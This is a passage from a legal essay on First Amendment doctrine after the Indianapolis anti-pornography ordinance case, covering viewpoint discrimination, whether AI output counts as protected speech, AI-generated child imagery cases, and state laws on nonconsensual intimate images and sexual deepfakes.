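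Critics soon argued that Canadian officials were using *Butler* against the people it was least meant to target. Police charged a gay bookshop in Toronto over a lesbian magazine, and a judge convicted the shop in 1993. Customs officers often delayed shipments to gay and lesbian bookshops and once detained two of Andrea Dworkin's own books. Opponents of the Indianapolis ordinance saw this as proof of what they had predicted.

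MacKinnon and Dworkin replied in 1994 that Customs had been doing this for years under its own rules. The dates partly support them, since Little Sisters, a gay and lesbian bookshop in Vancouver, sued over the seizures in 1990, two years before *Butler*. But the Toronto prosecution came after *Butler*, and the judge relied on it.

The Supreme Court of Canada decided the bookshop's case in *Little Sisters Book and Art Emporium v. Canada* (2000). It found that customs officers had unfairly singled out the shop, and it struck down a rule that made importers prove that their books were not obscene. But it kept the *Butler* test, which it said applied equally to gay and straight material, and blamed the officers for misusing it. Three dissenting judges thought the customs scheme itself gave too little protection against such misuse. The seizures are better evidence of how border officials use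 wide discretion than of how lawsuits would turn out. But under the Indianapolis ordinance, city officials would also have made the first decision in every case.

### What the decision binds

The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in *Hudnut* without giving reasons. Under *Hicks v. Miranda* (1975), lower courts must follow such summary rulings. In *Mandel v. Bradley* (1977), the Court said that a summary affirmance approves the result but not necessarily the lower court's reasoning. Lower courts may not reach the opposite conclusion on the precise issues that the case presented and necessarily decided. The Supreme Court gives its own summary rulings less weight than decisions it has explained, so it could depart from this one more easily.

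Under *Mandel*, the Supreme Court's affirmance requires every American court to accept that a law with the Indianapolis definition of pornography is invalid, as Judge Dimmick did in the Bellingham case. But courts outside the Seventh Circuit don't have to accept Easterbrook's reasoning about "mental intermediation" or his advice about coerced films. Baranetsky's claim that the affirmance gave his words the precedential weight of the Supreme Court is therefore too strong.

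The Seventh Circuit's opinion, as distinct from the Supreme Court's affirmance, binds federal trial courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and later Seventh Circuit panels normally follow it. Federal courts elsewhere and all state courts, including Indiana's, may treat it as persuasive or ignore it. A federal judge in Minnesota or California who hears a challenge to a law on AI-generated images must apply the Supreme Court's decisions on viewpoint discrimination, but can disagree with Easterbrook about nearly everything else.

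The opinion has had more influence than these rules require because law schools teach it and scholars cite it as a leading case on neutrality. Baranetsky connects it to *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), which struck down limits on corporate election spending. In her view, Easterbrook turned the marketplace of ideas from an argument for equal self-government into an argument for individual liberty. She concedes there may be no clear causal connection between the cases. Easterbrook himself cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, a campaign finance case from 1976, so the change was well underway before he wrote.

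### Viewpoint within unprotected speech

The Supreme Court explained its position more fully in *R.A.V.*, the St. Paul fighting-words case about teenagers who burned a cross in a Black family's yard. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the city's selective ban would in practice let one side of an argument use insults that the other side could not.

Kagan thought this reasoning closely resembled Easterbrook's. Only five justices joined the majority opinion, but she thought the other four hesitated because fighting words are unprotected anyway and the St. Paul ordinance did not mention viewpoint on its face. She expected that all nine would have rejected a law that openly distinguished racist or sexist speech from other speech outside the unprotected categories. The Indianapolis ordinance was close to such a law, so it would have been harder to defend after *R.A.V.* than before.

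Under *R.A.V.*, a city also cannot make the Indianapolis definition constitutional by adding the three *Miller* conditions and then banning only obscenity that subordinates women. But the Court allowed a law to single out part of an unprotected category if the reason for singling it out is the same reason the whole category lacks protection. In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), it relied on this exception to hold that a state may ban cross burning done to intimidate people, because cross burning is an especially frightening form of intimidation.

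### When evidence of harm matters

Indianapolis lost another speech case in 2001, *American Amusement Machine Association v. Kendrick*. According to Media Coalition's summary, the city had restricted minors' access to arcade games with "graphic violence" by adding such violence to its definition of material harmful to minors. Judge Richard Posner wrote for the Seventh Circuit that obscenity law deals mainly with offensiveness, while the city was claiming that the games made children violent. The city therefore needed evidence, and its studies did not show that games like those in its arcades had that effect. Posner suggested that a narrower ordinance might survive if the games used actors and convincingly simulated real death and mutilation.

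The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when it struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Scalia, who quoted Posner's opinion, wrote that California's research found at most a correlation between the games and small effects, such as children making louder noises shortly after playing. One of the state's experts had found similar effects from cartoons.

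Better evidence could in theory have saved the video game laws, but not the ordinance in *Hudnut*, which discriminated by viewpoint. The game laws singled out violence as a subject, whatever a game implied about it, so they faced strict scrutiny, which gives a legislature the chance to justify its law with evidence. *Brown* shows that the Court expects a great deal of proof.

### No new categories

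Another strategy is to ask the Court to declare a harmful kind of speech unprotected, but *United States v. Stevens* (2010) makes that very difficult. Robert Stevens had sold videos of dogfights, and a federal law made it a crime to sell depictions of animal cruelty. The government proposed that courts decide whether a kind of speech deserves protection by weighing its value against its harm to society. The Court rejected this as "startling and dangerous" and struck down the law, which it read as broad enough to cover hunting videos. Sunstein's argument depended on that kind of weighing, so *Stevens* weakened it considerably.

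*Stevens* also bears on Easterbrook's advice about coerced performers. Like him, the government relied on *Ferber*, the child pornography case, and argued that banning the videos would dry up the market for cruelty. The Court answered that *Ferber* was a special case because the market for child pornography was intrinsically related to the underlying abuse. A ban on selling coerced films might meet that standard if it covered only films made through a crime against the performer. But a legislature can't assume that it may ban a recording merely because the recorded conduct was illegal, which Easterbrook's gunpoint example might suggest.

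In *Paxton*, the Texas age-verification case, the Supreme Court somewhat weakened protection for sexual material by accepting a burden on adults who have a right to visit pornographic sites. But Texas required sites to check ages regardless of message, whether their films portrayed women as equals or as servants, and adults could still watch whatever they liked. The decision therefore helps states that regulate access to explicit material, but does little for a state that wants to ban some of it because of the message it conveys.

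### *Chiles* and the conduct argument

In *Chiles* (2026), Colorado argued that its ban on conversion therapy for minors regulated a "treatment," which was conduct, much as Indianapolis had argued that it was regulating subordination. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Supreme Court, answered that the First Amendment is "no word game" and that calling a counselor's words a treatment did not turn them into conduct. The case did not concern pornography, and neither the majority nor the concurrence cites *Hudnut*.

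He described two situations in which a law can restrict speech as a side effect of regulating conduct. In the first, the speech is closely tied to a separate unlawful act, such as an offer to sell contraband. In the second, the law is unrelated to the message, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops a protester from burning a flag. This distinction helps answer MacKinnon's argument about the "whites only" sign. The sign fits the first situation because it is part of an unlawful refusal of service. Selling a film in which a woman appears to enjoy humiliation would not normally fit either.

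Colorado also compared its law to malpractice suits, which can make a professional pay for bad advice. Gorsuch replied that a malpractice plaintiff must prove that the professional's breach of duty caused an injury, while Colorado could punish a counselor who had injured nobody. The Indianapolis trafficking claim had the same defect, since the complainant did not have to show that the material had hurt anyone. *Chiles* makes private suits that require proof of injury easier to defend than general bans, though it does not hold that all such suits are valid.

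Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, would have applied a more lenient test because states have long regulated medical care. She did not dispute that the law favored one viewpoint. Her position would not have helped Indianapolis, because its ordinance regulated films and books for the general public.

The majority did not formally hold that viewpoint discrimination is always unconstitutional. It said governments must "nearly always" abstain from it, and it sent the case back to the lower courts. The Volokh Conspiracy noted, however, that the opinion barely discusses compelling interests or less restrictive means, and that the case was largely decided once the Court found a viewpoint restriction. Colorado had cited evidence linking conversion therapy to depression and suicide attempts, but as in *Hudnut*, evidence of serious harm could not justify the viewpoint restriction.

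Kagan's concurrence in *Chiles*, which only Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined, shows that a neutral law might fare differently. She wrote that the Supreme Court applies its strictest test to content-based laws when there is a realistic possibility that officials are trying to suppress ideas, and has often relaxed it when there is not. One of her examples was *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), in which the Court upheld a rule against registering a trademark that names a living person without that person's consent. The rule applies whether the trademark praises or insults the person, so the government only has to check for consent.

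## Is AI output protected speech when it depicts no real person?

In *Vidal*, the trademark case that Justice Kagan cited, the government only had to check whether a living person had consented, which it cannot do for a sexual picture of a woman who does not exist. A law against such pictures usually has to be justified by their effect on viewers. *Hudnut* rejected that justification for books and films, but it can protect AI output only if the output is speech.

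### Whose speech is it?

A film producer in 1984 was obviously a speaker, but the speaker is harder to identify when a model generates a picture. The developer has never seen the picture, the user may have typed only a few words, and the software has no constitutional rights. Scholars who think the First Amendment covers the picture therefore disagree about whose right it protects.

Lemley, Henderson and Volokh, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), are inclined to treat AI output as protected speech. They think the developer's rights may be enough, but they put more weight on users' rights to speak and to listen. A novelist who publishes a love scene drafted by a chatbot is speaking, even if she wrote none of the sentences, and a man who asks for the same scene and reads it alone is at least a listener. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024), Volokh adds that existing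 exceptions, such as the one for defamation, still apply.

The right to listen doesn't depend on a human author. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court protected Americans' right to receive the material without considering whether the foreign senders had First Amendment rights.

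Others would protect the programmers or even the machine. Salib (2024) cites Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo, who treat a bot's output as its programmers' speech. Salib also cites Toni Massaro and Helen Norton, who think existing law does not rule out rights for a sufficiently complex AI. According to *AI & Freedom of Speech* (2026), they base this view on the courts' growing concern for listeners and on the desire to limit government suppression of speech.

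In *AI outputs are not protected speech*, Salib argues that a general-purpose model's output is not its developer's speech, because the model can produce almost any statement, including many that the developer never thought of and would reject. Salib compares the output to a child's remark, which is not her parents' speech. Salib also argues that an answer does not become the speech of the person who asked the question, and fears that protecting output would endanger safety rules for powerful models.

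This argument is fairly convincing for developers and for a user who types "surprise me." It is weaker for a user who keeps revising a prompt until the picture matches what he imagined, and it does not defeat the listener's right. The safety worry is legitimate, but *Rice*, the case about the murder manual, shows that a publisher can be liable for dangerous instructions even if they are speech.

If AI output had no protection at all, one city could apply the Indianapolis definition of pornography to AI systems alone, and another could require chatbots to describe women's submission as natural. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) defends protection on similar grounds, arguing that without it the government can determine what AI systems may produce.

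### What the judge in *Garcia* declined to hold

The best-known ruling on the question came in a suit that Megan Garcia filed against Character Technologies in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had used the company's Character.AI app to have conversations, some of them sexual, with chatbots, including one that played a *Game of Thrones* character.

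The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that the company asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that users had a First Amendment right to receive its chatbots' words. Garcia argued that machines have no intentions and that words without intention do not deserve protection. The company replied that the words were "pure speech," so the court did not need to look for an intended message.

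On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go forward. She agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law that barred young men, but not young women, from buying beer. But "at this stage" she was "not prepared to hold" that the output of the company's large language model (LLM) was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, but in her view it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech."

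Conway relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social networks choose which posts to show. Barrett had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide which ones qualify. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the tool's decisions than like a company's own message.

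The comparison is weak because Barrett was asking about the company's expression, while Conway had just allowed the company to rely on its users' right to listen. Listeners can have that right even if the company made no expressive choice. The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, a free speech group, also objected that the order overlooked some of the people whose rights were at stake.

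Conway held only that the company had not yet shown that AI output is speech. She did not hold that it is not speech or that the First Amendment does not protect it, so the company could try again later in the case. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, highlights the words "at this stage" for this reason. Because Conway is a trial judge, other courts do not have to follow her order.

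No appeals court reviewed the ruling before the case ended. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The question has since come up in a suit against OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University. A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield the company, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported in October 2026.

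### An invented woman, in a picture and in a story

Suppose courts treat AI output as speech, and a state makes developers liable to any woman for sexually explicit output that subordinates women. One user asks an image generator for an explicit picture of an imaginary adult woman who kneels before a man and enjoys obeying him. Another asks a chatbot for an erotic story on the same theme, also about an imaginary woman.

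The developer's liability would depend on what the picture implies about women, not on how explicit it is. The developer would owe nothing for an equally explicit picture that showed the same couple as equals. The law would therefore discriminate by viewpoint, as the Indianapolis ordinance did. This would be true whether the speech right belongs to the developer or the user, because the law would leave the user free to see one view of sex but not the other. Calling the claim a product defect would not solve this problem if a jury still had to find the model defective because of what its pictures implied about women.

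The case for liability is weaker for AI-generated images that depict no real person than it was for the films of 1984. Indianapolis could point to women whom producers had hurt on set, but no one posed for these images. The remaining harm depends on changing how viewers think about women, which is what Easterbrook meant by "mental intermediation."

A supporter of the law could answer that the model learned from photographs of real performers, and that producers may have coerced some of them. That coercion would be a serious wrong, but it would justify a law about which pictures developers may use to train a model rather than about its output. Such a law would apply equally to a model whose output only showed women as equals.

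AI might also condition users more strongly than films do, because it gives each user exactly the scene he asks for, as often as he likes. California made the related argument in *Brown*, the video game case, that games were especially harmful because players take part in the violence. The Supreme Court replied that interactive stories were nothing new, and that successful literature also draws readers in and makes them identify with the characters. Strong evidence about AI could help a state defend a viewpoint-neutral law but, as in *Hudnut*, it would not save this one.

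The story is even harder to restrict by law, because the First Amendment would protect the same story in a paperback unless it was obscene. The chatbot's role may weaken the developer's claim to be the speaker, but it does not affect the reader's interest in reading it.

Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, agrees that current doctrine protects AI-generated content, including sexual content, despite the harm it does. But Mei considers this a fault that risks detaching the First Amendment from its democratic purposes. Mei's conclusion that such content is protected also covers fakes of real people, where it is much easier to dispute.

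The state could drop the word "subordinates" and make developers liable for all explicit output. That law would be viewpoint-neutral, but it would probably fail strict scrutiny because age checks would restrict less speech. Narrower rules have a better chance of surviving. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes a California law that requires chatbot operators to take steps to limit the explicit content minors see. A state might also let adults refuse explicit output they never asked for, as householders could refuse sexual mail in *Rowan*.

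### What obscenity law could still reach

The picture and the story could both be obscene under the *Miller* test. In *Kaplan v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court held that even a book without pictures can be obscene, although prosecutions over text alone are rare. The woman's submission would not determine whether either work is obscene, because a jury would apply the same three conditions it applies to any other work.

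The *Miller* test requires a jury to consider the work as a whole, which is simple for a single picture but not for a chatbot conversation. If a user and a chatbot write a romance together over three months, the work might be one explicit reply or the entire conversation. The entire conversation is more likely to have serious literary value.

Developers could also argue that they did not know what their models had produced. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction under a Los Angeles ordinance that punished sellers for having obscene books in their shops even if they did not know what the books contained. The Court feared that sellers would stock only the books they had inspected. A developer that has never seen a user's picture is in a similar position to a bookseller who has not read a book, but a company that advertises its model as a way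 to make obscene pictures would have trouble claiming it did not know.

Users have separate protection for what they possess at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), after police found obscene films in a man's house, the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material there. Later decisions made clear that this right does not extend to having someone else supply the material. A state could therefore punish a company for knowingly sending a user an obscene picture that the user may lawfully keep at home.

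### Virtual children and the 2002 decision

The Supreme Court has most directly considered sexual images of invented people in a case about child pornography. *Ferber* had allowed states to ban the sale of child pornography, and *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) had allowed them to ban its possession at home. Both decisions rested on the abuse of real children. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, including images made without any child. A trade association for the adult entertainment industry challenged the law.

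In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down this part of the law. Because the ban was not limited to obscenity, the government had to rely on *Ferber*. The Court reasoned that *Ferber* was about how a work is made, and no child is involved in making a wholly computer-generated picture. The Court did not rule on altered photographs of real children.

The government had four further arguments:

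- **Grooming.** Abusers could use virtual images to seduce children. The Court replied that the government may not ban speech fit for adults because it might fall into children's hands.
- **Encouragement.** The images could whet pedophiles' appetites. The Court held that the "mere tendency" of speech to encourage crime is not enough, and that the government had shown only a remote connection to actual abuse.
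- **The market.** Virtual images could sustain the trade in real ones. The Court found this implausible, since few pornographers would risk prison for abusing children if they could sell an indistinguishable substitute.
- **Proof.** Prosecutors could have trouble showing that a picture was real. The Court said the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

The Court's answer to the argument about encouragement is close to Easterbrook's reasoning about mental intermediation but, unlike his opinion, it binds every American court. If what virtual child pornography might lead viewers to do does not justify banning it, the same concern can hardly justify banning images of invented adults.

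Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003. One of its provisions, Section 1466A, bans producing, distributing, receiving or possessing a visual depiction of a minor in sexually explicit conduct if the depiction is obscene, a requirement the 1996 ban lacked. It covers drawings and computer-generated images, and the minor need not exist. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images argued that the law could not apply because the children were fictional. The Eighth Circuit rejected that argument.

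### *United States v. Anderegg*

Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, is accused of using Stable Diffusion, an image model he had installed on his laptop, to make realistic sexual images of young children. Meta reported in October 2023 that an Instagram account had sent such images to a minor, and investigators traced the account to him. Announcing his arrest, the Justice Department said that AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) "is still CSAM." But the government concedes that the charged images do not show any actual child.

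Prosecutors charged Anderegg under Section 1466A with producing and distributing obscene images, and with possessing at least one. They also charged him with sending obscene material to a minor. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed. The Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal on August 25, 2026, in *United States v. Steven Anderegg*.

Judge Lee wrote that *Stanley* protects the possession of obscene material at home, whether it shows adults or invented children. The government argued that the software and the laptop had traveled in interstate commerce, but the films in *Stanley* almost certainly had too. *Osborne* did not apply because there was no real child to protect. The Supreme Court had rejected the government's other arguments in 2002. The Seventh Circuit had "some misgivings" about that result but considered itself bound by it.

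The decision covers only one defendant's possession at home, and the other charges remain. It does not settle whether a state may punish someone for generating an obscene picture on his own computer and showing it to nobody. He would be protected for keeping the picture but might still be punished for making it, which is odd when he does both on the same laptop within a few seconds.

For images, the main rules are now as follows.

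| What the image shows | Keeping it at home | Distributing it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented adult, explicit but not obscene | Protected | Protected, though a state may require age checks |
| Invented adult, obscene | Protected | Punishable |
| Invented child, not obscene | Protected | Protected |
| Invented child, obscene | Protected in the Seventh Circuit | Punishable |
| Real child, sexually explicit | Punishable | Punishable |

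An invented person has no date of birth, so the line between adult and child depends on appearance and context. A user can ask for a woman of 25 and still get a figure who looks 14. A developer that permits adult content therefore has to examine the pictures as well as the prompts.

### Does realism undermine the 2002 reasoning?

Lee, joined by Judge Kolar, wrote a concurrence in *Anderegg* asking the Supreme Court for guidance. In 2002 Justice Clarence Thomas had warned that technology might one day make it impossible to prove that a picture showed a real child. He thought the government might then have a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of lawful images. Lee cited experts who think that day may have come. Investigators can spend time searching for children who do not exist, and abusers can make real photographs look computer-generated.

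The concurrence also raised a point the government had not argued. Researchers found hundreds of images of real abuse in a major dataset used to train image models. If developers or users want more such images for training, synthetic pictures could increase demand for real ones. That would connect synthetic pictures to actual children in a way the Court did not consider in 2002.

Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the Supreme Court could not have imagined AI-generated material on this scale and should at least reconsider its reasoning. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Court to clarify the law.

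The opposite answer is that realism does not change the central reason for the 2002 decision. If the child in a picture is invented, no one abused a child to make it, however lifelike it looks. The Court had already considered the problem of telling real pictures from fake ones, and said that lawful speech does not lose protection by resembling unlawful speech.

Evidence that such images lead to abuse also remains weak. The Supreme Court had left room for the government to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection," but the Seventh Circuit found that the government had mostly repeated its old arguments. The judges reviewed some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. A 2021 US Sentencing Commission study found that 43.9 percent of possession offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during their offense. In 2012, the commission had reported that, according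 to most research, viewing child pornography does not cause people to commit sex offenses if they have no other risk factors.

The case for reconsidering Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition is strongest on proof and training data, because those facts have changed since the 2002 decision. It is weaker on grooming and encouragement, where the government has offered little new evidence. Section 1466A already lets prosecutors charge people who distribute obscene images of invented children, so a new exception would mainly affect possession at home and images that are not obscene.

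Even if the Supreme Court created such an exception, it would do little to justify a law against images of invented adults. Prosecutors need to tell real child pornography from synthetic images because the real kind is always a crime. Making explicit films with consenting adults is generally legal, so prosecutors rarely need to know whether an adult in a picture exists. The question would matter if a producer who had coerced a performer claimed the film was AI-generated, but a ban on depicting women as submissive would not help prosecutors answer it.

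## Why have laws on nonconsensual sexual images survived where the ordinance failed?

When a picture shows a real person, a law can make liability depend on whether that person consented. By January 2022, 48 states had made it a crime to distribute intimate images without the subject's consent, and no court ruling against such a law had survived appeal, as the Indiana Supreme Court noted in *State v. Katz* (2022). The leading cases concerned genuine photographs and videos. Fakes are harder to fit into the courts' reasoning, because a picture that software made up reveals nothing private about the person in it.

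### Consent in place of viewpoint

Suppose two men each post a private video of a former girlfriend. In one video the couple treat each other as equals, and in the other the woman is tied up and seems to enjoy it. The Indianapolis definition could have covered only the second video. Under the newer laws both men are liable, but neither would be if the woman had consented to the posting. The prosecutor must prove who is in the video, what it exposes and that the woman did not consent, but can ignore what the video implies about women. Easterbrook's advice on coerced performers also depended on consent.

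The injury is also different. The woman loses control over who sees her body as soon as a stranger opens the file, even if he thinks no less of her or of women in general. Some later harm does depend on what viewers think, as when an employer sees the video and fires her, but by then she has already been personally wronged. The trafficking claim in Indianapolis required no individual victim.

These laws are still hard to defend under the First Amendment, because they are content-based and cover many images that are not obscene.

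### Five prosecutions

Between 2019 and 2022, the highest courts in five states upheld laws on nonconsensual sexual images. According to the opinion in *Vermont v. VanBuren*, available on Justia, Rebekah VanBuren found nude pictures that another woman had sent privately to Anthony Coon. VanBuren posted them from his Facebook account, tagged the woman and threatened to ruin her.

Bethany Austin, the defendant in the Illinois Supreme Court's *People v. Austin* (2019), was more sympathetic. She and her fiancé shared an iCloud account, so when a neighbor texted him nude pictures of herself, they also appeared on Austin's iPad. After the couple separated, he told family and friends that Austin was crazy and no longer cooked or did chores. She responded with a letter giving her side, and attached his texts with the neighbor and four of the pictures.

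Michael Casillas used a former girlfriend's login to obtain a video of her having sex with another man, then sent it to 44 people and posted it online. The trial court sentenced him to 23 months in prison, according to the Minnesota Supreme Court's *State v. Casillas* (2020). In the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals' *Ex Parte Jordan Jones* (2021), prosecutors alleged that Jones had disclosed a woman's nude photograph and revealed her identity. The Indiana defendant, Conner Katz, secretly filmed his girlfriend performing oral sex on him and sent the video to someone else, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *State v. Katz* (2022).

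People often call such laws "revenge porn" laws, but the Illinois court pointed out that some people distribute these images for money, notoriety or entertainment, or for no particular reason.

### Why the courts did not treat the images as unprotected speech

Several of these states argued that the First Amendment does not protect such images at all. Vermont, for example, argued that they were obscene. The Vermont justices answered that obscenity law protects the sensibilities of people who see the material, while Vermont's law on these images protects the person in the picture. A viewer also cannot tell from a picture whether its subject agreed to its release. The Minnesota court gave the example of a man who, against his wife's wishes, shares a picture of her breastfeeding. The law could cover that picture even though nobody would call it obscene.

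The states' other proposal was to treat serious invasions of privacy as a new category of unprotected speech. In 1890, Samuel Warren and future Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis argued in a famous article for a legal right to privacy, partly because new cameras could photograph people without their knowledge. Courts later let people sue over the publication of intimate facts of no legitimate public concern. The Vermont justices noted that the U.S. Supreme Court had never struck down a restriction that protected a private person from such an invasion in a purely private matter.

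The courts in Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana all declined to treat nonconsensual sexual images as a new category of unprotected speech. *Stevens*, the animal cruelty case, had made them wary of creating one, and they left that decision to the U.S. Supreme Court. The laws therefore had to be justified as restrictions on protected speech.

### Which test applied

The Illinois court applied only intermediate scrutiny, for two reasons. It considered the law content-neutral because the same picture is legal to share with consent, so liability depends on how someone obtained and published it. It also held that the law regulated speech on purely private matters, which gets less protection than speech on public issues.

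Texas and Indiana rejected the argument that such laws are content-neutral. The Texas judges observed that the law punished only disclosures of nudity and sex, and that the harm comes from the intimacy of what the picture shows. This is more convincing than the Illinois reasoning. A person who forwards a private photograph of a friend crying commits no crime under these laws, because they apply only to certain kinds of pictures. The Illinois court's point about private matters is stronger, and other courts used it to explain why the state's interest was compelling. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review *Austin* in 2020, but that does not mean it endorsed the ruling.

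The laws in Vermont, Minnesota, Texas and Indiana survived strict scrutiny, which few laws do. In *State v. VanBuren* (2019), the Vermont Supreme Court found that the state had a compelling interest because the images had no connection to matters of public concern and the injuries were substantial. Courts cited a 2016 study in which 4 percent of American internet users, or about 10.4 million people, said someone had posted explicit images of them without consent or threatened to. They also compared the images to medical records, bank data and Social Security numbers, whose disclosure the law already restricts.

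One Vermont justice, Marilyn Skoglund, disagreed, writing that the state could not override free speech to protect "people from their own folly," according to Courthouse News. Her argument would be weak in Katz's case, since his girlfriend did not know he was filming. It also treats sending a picture to one person as consent to its release to everyone, a view the Illinois court rejected.

### How narrow the laws had to be

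The courts found the laws narrow enough, although the laws differed considerably in the intent they required. Vermont required proof that the defendant intended to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce the victim, or to profit. Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana required no such intent, and it was enough that the defendant should have known the victim had not consented.

That lower standard drew opposition from the organizations that had fought Indianapolis. The American Booksellers Association, the lead plaintiff in *Hudnut*, joined a brief against Minnesota's law, and Michael Bamberger, the booksellers' lawyer in the 1980s, was one of the attorneys who filed it. Media Coalition's *Minnesota v. Casillas* explains that the brief objected because the law required no intent to harm and allowed a conviction for mere negligence about consent. The Minnesota Supreme Court unanimously upheld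 the law.

The Texas judges worried about people who receive a nude picture with no hint of where it came from and pass it on. The Texas law did not clearly require that such a person know anything about consent, so the court read that requirement into it. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the victim had not consented, or consciously disregarded a substantial risk that the victim had not. The opinion was unpublished, which limits its authority, but a Texas appeals court adopted the same reading that November, according to a case summary by the state's association of prosecutors (TDCAA, 2021).

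Indiana's law addressed the same problem by excluding most third parties. It applied only if the person in the picture had taken it and sent it directly to the defendant, or if the defendant had taken it in that person's presence. It also exempted images distributed to report a crime. Katz's lawyer raised the case of Anthony Weiner, a congressman whose explicit photographs caused a political scandal. The Indiana court agreed that prosecuting someone for giving such pictures to the press might be a problem, but said such a defendant could raise the issue in their own case.

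Critics also argued that a right to sue would restrict less speech than a criminal law. The trial judge in Vermont struck down the state's law partly for this reason, and the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin's *Illinois revenge porn law survives high court challenge* (2019) reports the same objection to the Illinois law. The Indiana court answered that civil remedies were insufficient, citing a survey in which people who admitted sharing such images said that prison or sex offender registration would have deterred them most. Such self-reports are weak evidence. The dispute still helps victims who want to sue, because the critics were offering civil liability as the milder alternative.

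The prosecution of VanBuren herself failed because the state had no evidence that Coon had promised to keep the pictures private or was close enough to the woman for her to expect him to. Sharing the pictures was a crime only if she had a reasonable expectation of privacy, a requirement that would defeat many cases about fakes.

### What a fake discloses

A nudification tool fabricates the body it shows, so the image reveals no private fact about its subject, and nobody obtained it from her in confidence. The version of Indiana's law that the court upheld in *Katz* did not cover such images. The legislature added computer-generated images in 2024, which removed one of the limits that had persuaded the court the law was narrow.

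A court considering a law on sexual deepfakes therefore cannot simply repeat the reasoning of the five state cases, and the state needs to explain the harm in another way. The comparison with medical records fails, for example, because a law against disclosing someone's diagnosis does not forbid inventing one.

In a 2025 review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, Jacob Noti-Victor reported that at least 26 states had laws against making or distributing sexual deepfakes. These laws typically cover realistic depictions of an identifiable person, do not require intent to deceive or harm, and apply even if the picture is labeled as fake. Defamation, the most obvious theory, therefore cannot explain them. A woman may be able to sue for libel if a colleague posts a fake nude of her as if it were real, but probably not if he writes "AI-generated" across it.

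The existing privacy claims fit no better. The claim for publishing private facts requires a true fact, while the claim for "false light," which covers highly offensive false portrayals, requires a falsehood, so a clear label may defeat it too. Claims for using someone's name or face without permission usually require that the defendant used it commercially or gained some advantage, so they cover an advertiser who uses an actress's face but usually not a schoolboy who humiliates a classmate.

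*Don't Believe Your Eyes* (2023) recommends a more general claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress. It covers extreme and outrageous conduct that causes severe distress, whether or not anyone was deceived, and it needs no new statute. But in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected this claim when the Reverend Jerry Falwell, a prominent preacher, sued over a parody that described him having drunken sex with his mother. The Court thought "outrageousness" was too subjective a standard for speech about public figures, since jurors might punish opinions they dislike. A private woman whose classmate makes a nude image of her has a much better case than Falwell, because the picture contributes nothing to public debate.

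### Sobel's account

In *A Real Account of Deep Fakes* (2026), the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel argues that these laws address a distinct wrong, the outrageous use of a person's image in itself. He writes that the typical law covers material that "neither discloses true facts nor asserts false ones." He thinks the laws protect people against an injury that neither privacy law nor defamation law recognizes, and that covering such material does not make them too broad.

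Sobel explains the difference with a distinction from semiotics, the study of signs. Some pictures are evidence of what they show. A photograph of a woman undressing exists because she undressed in front of a camera. Other pictures, such as drawings, only resemble their subject. A sexual deepfake looks like evidence but is closer to a drawing, and Sobel argues that the reasons for restricting the first kind of picture do not necessarily justify restricting the second. He compares deepfake laws to bans on burning flags, which also target an outrageous use of an image.

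Sobel's comparison with flag burning should worry legislators, because the Supreme Court struck down bans on it. So should his comparison with written sexual fantasies about real people. In the "cannibal cop" case, a New York police officer had written online about kidnapping, cooking and eating women he knew, and a federal appeals court refused to treat his fantasies as a criminal conspiracy. Sobel asks what makes a picture that everyone knows is fake different from an explicit story that a man may write about his neighbor.

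The best explanation is that a realistic picture can harm the woman it depicts in ways a story cannot. Seeing it is much like seeing her naked, even if it is labeled fake, and a viewer may find it hard to forget the image when he meets her. She can't prove that the body is not hers without showing her own. Anyone can also crop out a label, and the next person to receive the picture may think it is real. These points support a law limited to realistic images, but the point about viewers' memories is uncomfortably close to the harm that Easterbrook said could not justify the Indianapolis ordinance. The difference is that the woman is objecting to what someone did with her own face, and the law can protect her without condemning any idea.

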